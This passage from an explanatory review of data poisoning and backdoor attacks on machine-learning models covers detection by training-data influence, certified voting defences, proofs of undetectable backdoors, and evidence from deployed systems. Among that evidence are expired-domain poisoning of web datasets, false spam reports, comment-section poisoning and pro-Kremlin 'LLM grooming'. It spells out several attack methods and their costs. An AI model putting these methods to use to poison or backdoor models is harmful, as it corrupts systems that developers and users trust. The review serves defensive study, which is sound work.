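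For each suspect input, the developer calculates the influence of every training example and looks for an unusual number of very high values. They rank the inputs by this number, take the most suspicious one, remove the training examples that influence it most, and retrain. They repeat the removal and retraining until the model changes its prediction on that input.

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the removal step on four published attacks, starting each time from a target they knew.

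| Attack | Success rate before | Poisoned examples removed | Clean examples removed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in spoken digits | 99.8% | 98.4% | 0.07% | 0 |
| Backdoor in CIFAR-10 images | 90.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% | −0.1 points |
| Targeted poisoning of film-review sentiment | 97.9% | 99.6% | 0.02% | +0.2 points |
| Targeted poisoning of CIFAR-10 images | 77.9% | 65.1% | 0.02% | 0 |

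The attack's success rate on the chosen target necessarily fell to zero every time, because the procedure continues until the target's prediction changes. The small loss of clean data is more impressive. Removing the examples behind one target also made a backdoor fail on most other targets. For the spoken digits, the success rate across all targets fell from 100% to 4.7%.

The method also ranked targets nearly perfectly for both backdoors and the attack on film reviews, and it usually put the target first for the targeted attack on images. But a ranking puts some input first even when the model is clean, and these tests don't give a false-alarm rate for deciding whether an attack has happened.

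The target also has to be among the inputs the developer examines. For a backdoor, the developer needs an input containing the trigger, and may not have one until the attacker uses the trigger. Screening every incoming email would mean comparing each one with all 50,000 training emails at each saved copy of the filter. The computation also grows with the size of the model, and the film-review model, RoBERTa, has 125 million parameters.

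Hammoudeh and Lowd list three cases in which the method may fail: the attacker needs very few examples, the poison makes up a large share of the data (such as 10%), or the poisoned examples have no more influence than clean ones. They tested the last case by redesigning the targeted image attack to keep its influence scores low. The target's average rank slipped only from 1.16 to 1.28. Because computer memory was limited, they had to use a weaker version of the attack, which succeeded 64.3% of the time instead of 77.9%, so an attacker with more memory might hide the target better.

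### Certified defences

A certified defence limits the effect of poisoned data without trying to detect it. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. A hash of each example determines its part, so adding or removing one example doesn't move any others to a different part.

Suppose a developer splits 50,000 training emails among 50 spam filters, about 1,000 each. When the attacker's fraudulent invoice arrives, 38 filters vote "spam" and 12 vote "legitimate". Each email that the attacker added to the training data can have affected only one filter, so it can switch at most one vote. Twelve such emails could change the vote to 26 to 24, which is still "spam", and a thirteenth could produce a tie.

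In general, the number of changes that a prediction is certain to withstand is

ρ = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋,

where n₁ is the number of votes for the winning label and n₂ is the number for its closest rival. The value of t is 1 if a tie would go to the rival and 0 if it wouldn't, and the brackets mean rounding down. For the invoice, ρ is 13 if ties count as "spam" and 12 if they count as "legitimate". Altering an existing email counts as two changes, because the old version leaves one part and the new version may join another. A guarantee against 12 changes therefore covers only six altered emails.

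The developer doesn't need to know the target, the trigger or the attacker's method. They don't need clean data either, because the guarantee means that if their data differ from the clean data by at most ρ changes, training on the clean data would have given the same answer. But they do need some reason to believe that the attacker made at most ρ changes.

Levine and Feizi measured how many changes the vote could withstand while still classifying at least half of the test images correctly.

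| Data | Number of models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated for half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 60,000 images | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits, 60,000 images | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| German traffic signs, 39,209 images | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs, 39,209 images | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
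| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

The guarantee is strong for handwritten digits, which a model can learn from a few dozen examples. For CIFAR-10, it covers fewer changes than many of the attacks described earlier make. StingRay used an average of 16 poisoned images, and gradient matching altered 500, which counts as 1,000 changes. With 50 models, no prediction can be guaranteed against more than 25 changes. More models raise this limit, but each model then learns from fewer images and makes more mistakes, so the votes are more divided.

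If the attacker can change only labels, every model can safely learn from all the images as long as it sees labels for only its own part of the training data. With 1,000 models, this version was 89% accurate on CIFAR-10, and for half of the test images it withstood 392 false training labels. It suits attacks like the truck relabelling but offers no guarantee against altered images.

The loss of accuracy can be much larger on harder tasks. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested the method on 1.28 million small ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. A single network was 52.5% accurate. Dividing the data among three networks reduced this to 35.9%, and dividing it among 16 reduced it to 18.3%, with a guarantee that covered at most eight changes. The 16 networks could be narrower and took 2.9 hours to train in total, compared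 with 5.3 hours for the single network, but they took 119 seconds to classify 50,000 photographs instead of 15.

Voting may also reduce accuracy most on rare classes. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that a neural network can learn a rare case from one or two examples, and that certified defences prevent this by limiting the effect of any one example. Splitting the roughly 182 training trucks in Dahme's dataset among 50 models would leave each with three or four.

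The vote can still weaken an attack that exceeds the guarantee. Wang and Feizi poisoned 32 photographs with a black square as the trigger. The attack success rate was 70.3% against one network and 22.5% against 16 voting networks. With 128 poisoned photographs, it was 95.0% against one network and 83.5% against 16. With 384, the vote made almost no difference.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains larger guarantees by using each training example in several models. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), both voting methods are within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the paper's conjecture is true and the models learn from as little data as possible. If the conjecture holds, large improvements would have to come from models that need fewer examples.

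### What a detector can and can't know

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that nobody can tell a trigger from an ordinary feature of the data without further assumptions. They pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet and left the labels correct. The trained network then tended to classify other things as cats when they wore hats. Someone who sees only the training data can't know whether an attacker added the hats or people like to photograph cats in hats. Even without poisoning, adding a tennis ball to a picture could make an ImageNet network classify it as a tennis ball, and earlier researchers found that antlers have a similar effect on CIFAR-10 networks.

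This argument rests on examples and does not prove a result about every possible detector. It applies to a developer who does not know what the data should look like or what kind of trigger to expect. A developer with a signed copy of the original photographs could compare the two sets and see that someone had added hats.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature's strength as

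s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

where g(k) is the model's average output on examples with the feature after training on k other examples that have it. The output measures how strongly the model favours the example's training label. Their detector removes the examples that contain the strongest feature. If that turns out to be a natural feature, such as a tennis ball, the detector will remove harmless pictures. They reply that the natural feature would then have made a better trigger than the attacker's. That is a fair defence of the definition, but it doesn't help a developer who needs those pictures. Measuring strength directly is also expensive. To do it for one small red square in CIFAR-10, they trained 100,000 models, though their practical detector uses an approximation.

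*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves stronger limits, but for a more powerful attacker. In its example, a bank pays a dishonest company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company adds a hidden routine that checks whether small details of an application, such as the last digits of the amount, contain a valid digital signature. If they do, the model reverses its decision. Only someone with the company's secret key can produce a valid signature.

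The company can do this to any model. If nobody can forge the signatures, the bank can't feasibly find any input on which the honest and backdoored models differ, so their accuracies would be practically the same on any test set the bank could assemble. This proof covers a bank that can only submit applications and read the decisions, so a bank that inspected the model itself might find the routine.

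A second proof covers a bank that can inspect the whole model and its training data. The company trains the model as agreed but secretly chooses the starting numbers that are supposed to be random. Under standard assumptions about the difficulty of certain mathematical problems, no efficient method can distinguish the result from a clean model. But the proof applies only to two simple kinds of model, one based on random features and the other a network with a single hidden layer, and not to the deep networks that most developers use. Someone who can only alter training data also can't use this attack, because they don't choose the random numbers.

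Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors made by poisoning data probably can't be undetectable in this sense, because spectral methods can find them. They don't prove this, and Khaddaj and colleagues cite attacks against such methods that weaken the suggestion.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who wants a model to respond to every input that follows a secret rule, and who can teach the rule only through the labels of training examples. The paper proves that the attacker cannot teach a rule that a developer with full access to the model could not learn from the same number of correctly labelled examples. If training succeeds, the training procedure has learned the rule from the attacker's examples, so the developer could learn it by running the same procedure.

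Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. The easy rule was that the number in one secret position had to be at least 512. The hard rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16. The attacker used 10,000 triggered examples, and the developer had a labelled sample of the same size. The table also includes three published attacks on language models. Accuracy is measured on new inputs, and guessing would give 50%.

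| Secret rule | Accuracy of the attacker's model | Accuracy of the developer's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| One number in the list (easy) | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Weighted sum of the list (hard) | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure (Hidden Killer) | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style (StyleBkd) | 79% | 80% |
| Pattern of word choice (BITE) | 90% | 88% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models still learned to separate most of the triggered and ordinary examples they had trained on, but couldn't apply the rule to new ones. The result therefore provides little reassurance about targeted poisoning, where the attacker needs to change only one known prediction. The proof also does not cover attacks that optimise the training inputs themselves, as many clean-label attacks do.

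The proof's main limitation is that it assumes the developer already has labelled examples of the trigger. It doesn't show how to discover that a backdoor exists or how to obtain those examples. Kaneko tried to obtain them from the backdoored model with PICCOLO, an existing program that searches for likely triggers. Each secret rule required between one and ten particular phrases to appear together. With one or two phrases, the developer needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, they needed roughly three times as many, and with ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The program also searched for inputs that would make the model produce a particular sentence, which Kaneko supplied because he had planted it. A developer who suspected a backdoor wouldn't normally know what response to look for.

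## Evidence from deployed systems

In the experiments described so far, researchers poisoned the data themselves and knew what to look for. Someone investigating a deployed system has to show that an attacker tried to alter the training data, that the altered data reached the model, and that the model behaved differently because of it. To confirm that the attack preserved accuracy, the investigator also has to know how accurate the model would have been without it. None of the public cases below meets all of these requirements, so none is a confirmed example of an attacker poisoning a deployed model without lowering its overall accuracy.

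### False reports to Gmail's spam filter

Gmail's spam filter learns from messages that users mark as "not spam", and attackers can abuse these reports to influence it. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), a first-hand account from Google, describes how some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of their spam as legitimate. Google saw at least four large attempts to poison the filter between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

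This is good evidence that attackers try to poison deployed models, because Bursztein was describing his own employer's system. But he doesn't say how Google noticed the attempts, whether any of them changed the filter's behaviour, or whether its accuracy fell. Google may not have needed to measure accuracy, since it could detect a flood of "not spam" reports by counting them. But a spammer who wanted to get one invoice through might send too few reports to stand out.

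Bursztein recommends limiting how much of the training data any small group of users can supply. This works against mass reporting even if the developer can't measure how the reports affect the model. He also recommends running the new classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic and comparing their outputs. This doesn't require correct labels and can reveal changed predictions even when accuracy stays the same. But retraining on clean data also changes many predictions, as Jordan's experiments showed, so a developer would need to know how many changes are normal.

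Bursztein also recommends a "golden dataset" of known attacks and ordinary content that a new classifier must label correctly before launch. He recommends this accuracy test for catching attacks that cause a significant regression. It would catch an attack on a single invoice only if the dataset happened to include a similar one.

### How cheaply an outsider could alter web data

Spammers can reach Gmail's training data through ordinary accounts, but an attacker who wants to poison a model trained on the web first has to get material into the right dataset. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that this can be cheap.

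Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images separately, so anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can replace the images hosted there. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public image dataset, or about 40,000 images. Newer datasets are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M came out, 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that anyone could have bought for less than $1,000 in total.

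The researchers bought a few such domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests they received. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They returned error messages instead of images, so they didn't poison anyone's data.

To see what an attacker could have achieved, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. They deliberately did not study whether poisoning can be stealthy, so their work is evidence that attackers can gain access to training data, but not that such attacks leave overall accuracy unchanged.

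Volunteers usually undo vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, but developers train models on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia. A false edit made shortly before a snapshot stays in that copy permanently, even if a volunteer soon removes it from the live page.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that anyone had already used the expired-domain attack. They searched for domains that had changed hands and whose images had changed since the dataset came out. In CC3M, a smaller collection for which they had the original images, one domain fitted this pattern, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. They found no sign of an attack in LAION-400M, but 183 million of its roughly 408 million images had changed by the time they last downloaded it, and they could examine only a few thousand domains closely. The search covered one method of attack on two datasets, and it could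 have missed a small attack in the domains they didn't examine.

The researchers told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the problem and recommended hash checks, which six adopted. But three datasets released after the paper first appeared still had no hashes.

### Poisoning through comment sections

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much text posted in website comments would end up in a language model's training data. They took pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and replaced real comments in these offline copies with their own text. They then ran the pages through the tools developers use to extract and filter text.

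| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes general rules, such as limits on length and repetition | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages | 0.13% |

At this rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, and post on the 6,400 or so that have comment sections, to get 250 poisoned pages into the training data. Graf and colleagues chose 250 because that many documents were enough to plant a backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues. The comparison makes the attack look easier than it is, because the documents in those experiments averaged about 1,700 tokens, whereas the comments averaged 37.5 words. The estimate also assumes that the attacker can post on every page with comments and that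 no moderator deletes the posts.

In a separate experiment, Graf and colleagues trained small language models on text that favoured one of two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. The models' output then favoured the attacker's choice. After further training on clean conversations, about 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model and less than 15% in the larger ones. These models had at most 1.3 billion parameters, so it's unclear how much of the effect would survive in a commercial chatbot.

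### Training and web search

A chatbot can repeat a false claim because its developers trained it on the claim, or because it found the claim in a web search while answering a question. Only the first is data poisoning. A search result can make an answer wrong without changing the model, and the effect ends once the search no longer returns the page.

News reports often confuse training-data poisoning with false content that chatbots find through web search. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page in which he falsely ranked himself as the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Leading chatbots repeated the claim in less than 24 hours. Developers take much longer than that to train and release a new model, so the chatbots almost certainly found the page through web search.

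The confusion between training data and search results also affects the best-known case, the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. In March 2025, the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers to relevant questions. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) presents this as a finding about training data, but the NewsGuard statement it quotes refers to "retrieved data", meaning pages found by search.

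Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure. They put 13 questions to four chatbots, repeating each one in two countries and with four separate copies of each chatbot. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) referred to Pravda sites, but only four of these used the links to support a false claim. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions and for counting some answers in which the chatbot had identified the claim as disinformation.

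Nearly all the references to Pravda sites came in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream media hadn't covered. Alyukov and colleagues attribute them to "data voids", subjects on which a search finds few reliable sources. They argue that if someone had successfully manipulated the training data, the references would have appeared across many kinds of question. But planted falsehoods should also work best on rarely discussed subjects, which weakens this argument. The links are better evidence that the references came from web search. The 5% figure is also less precise than you would expect from a sample of 416, because the sample covers only 13 different questions.

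Later studies got very different results depending on the questions they used and what they counted. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about seven in ten answers to questions on contested topics with little reliable coverage. It attributes the results to web search.

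A NATO research centre studied 31,739 chatbot answers to questions about elections in Latvia and Sweden. According to Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence*, only 44 of the 4,531 citations of hostile sources were to the Pravda network. The chatbots cited the Russian foreign ministry and long-established state media far more often. These figures count the sources chatbots cite, so they provide little evidence about training.

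### Evidence that propaganda reached training data

Researchers can test for an effect on training by searching the training data or by questioning a model without web access. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that an audit of Common Crawl found material from the Pravda network, the Russian broadcaster RT, and Glassbridge, an operation close to the Chinese government. In some cases, a major open-weights model (one that anyone can download) could reproduce such material almost word for word.

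This is the strongest evidence here that propaganda reached a model through training, but it doesn't establish that the Pravda network was the source. As Meduza notes, the network copies its articles from other pro-Kremlin sources, so the model may have learned the same sentences from the originals. A model that can complete a propaganda article also won't necessarily state the article's claims as fact when someone asks an ordinary question. Showing that the training material has that effect would require comparing the model's answers with those of a model trained without it.

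This evidence does not rely on overall accuracy, and developers did not need to measure accuracy to respond. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes the training of a language model, includes the Pravda network among the domains that the model's developers filtered out of the training text. They could do this without measuring how the articles would have affected the model, but only because other researchers had already identified the network's sites.

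The network's purpose is also uncertain. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the researchers who coined the term "LLM grooming" for this tactic refer only to "potential intent".

Leaked documents show the intent of another Russian operation more clearly. Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, a Ukrainian article based on Bloomberg's reporting, describes plans by the Social Design Agency, a company under American, British and EU sanctions. The agency planned about 200,000 web pages and monthly edits for Germany, to influence search results and "train" six AI platforms. A former US official told reporters that the agency was trying to reach chatbots indirectly, by filling search results with its material, so the plan may depend mainly on search even though it uses the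 word "train". The documents are evidence of what the agency wanted to do, and none of the effects Glavcom describes is a change in a trained model.

### Activists who want models to fail

Futurism reports that Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, openly aims to sabotage AI companies' models by getting their web crawlers to collect poisoned data. The project has had no confirmed effect on a deployed model. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* points out that companies filter and review data before training, which makes commercial models harder to poison.

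The project's members want to make models worse in general, which is availability poisoning. Even if they succeeded, the attack wouldn't preserve accuracy, and benchmarks are good at detecting such attacks.

A related Reddit group, r/poison, has had a visible effect, but apparently only on search. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), misinformation groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A model that summarizes search results can repeat a false post even if the model itself has not changed.

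### What organisations check

No published count appears to support the occasional claim that overall accuracy is the most widely used safeguard against poisoning. Such a count would require asking many organisations which checks they run and which of those they rely on to detect tampering.

In 2020, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues published interviews with 28 organisations, most of which lacked the tools to protect their machine-learning systems. Kathrin Grosse and colleagues later surveyed 139 practitioners about attacks and defences. Both studies came before ChatGPT, so they're a poor guide to current practice. The newer NIST work by Rao and colleagues didn't count how many organisations use each method.

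Government guidance can't fill this gap, because it sets out what agencies want organisations to do. In 2025, CISA and partner agencies in the United States and abroad issued an information sheet on AI data security. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* notes that the sheet treats data as a critical part of the AI supply chain that affects every phase of a system's life. The agencies recommend digital signatures, records of where data came from, and monitoring.

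### Why the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence

A successful attack becomes a public case only if somebody notices the wrong prediction, suspects the training data, finds the altered examples and publishes the result. A fraudulent invoice that gets through a spam filter looks like any other mistake. Outsiders usually lack the data and saved models needed to trace an error to its source. The company that built the system has them, but may not want to publish what it finds.

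Suppose each successful attack has a probability d of becoming public. If k attacks succeed independently, the chance that none becomes public is

(1 − d)ᵏ.

If each successful attack has a 50% chance of becoming publicly known, there is only a 0.1% chance that ten attacks all stay unknown. If each has a 2% chance, the probability that all ten stay unknown is 82%, and even for 50 attacks it is 36%. Nobody knows the real chance of an attack becoming public, but it should be much lower for an attack on one prediction than for one that makes a chatbot write nonsense. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore reasonable evidence against frequent, conspicuous poisoning, but weak evidence against targeted poisoning.

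We would also expect this if hardly anyone had tried targeted poisoning, because attackers often have easier options. Bursztein describes a spammer who tried to get around Gmail's filter by adding an invisible attachment full of reputable web addresses. Criminals could also pay for services that tested malicious files against antivirus tools until the files went undetected. Neither method requires access to training data, and the attacker quickly finds out whether it worked. The journalist with the hot-dog page needed 20 minutes and got his result within a day. Someone who poisons web pages to influence training may wait months for a developer to train a new model, and can't be sure that the developer will collect the pages or that the effect will survive later training.

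The attempts that become public are also likely to be unusually easy to notice. Google could only disclose spammers it had detected, such as those who sent huge numbers of false reports, and not any it had mistaken for ordinary users.
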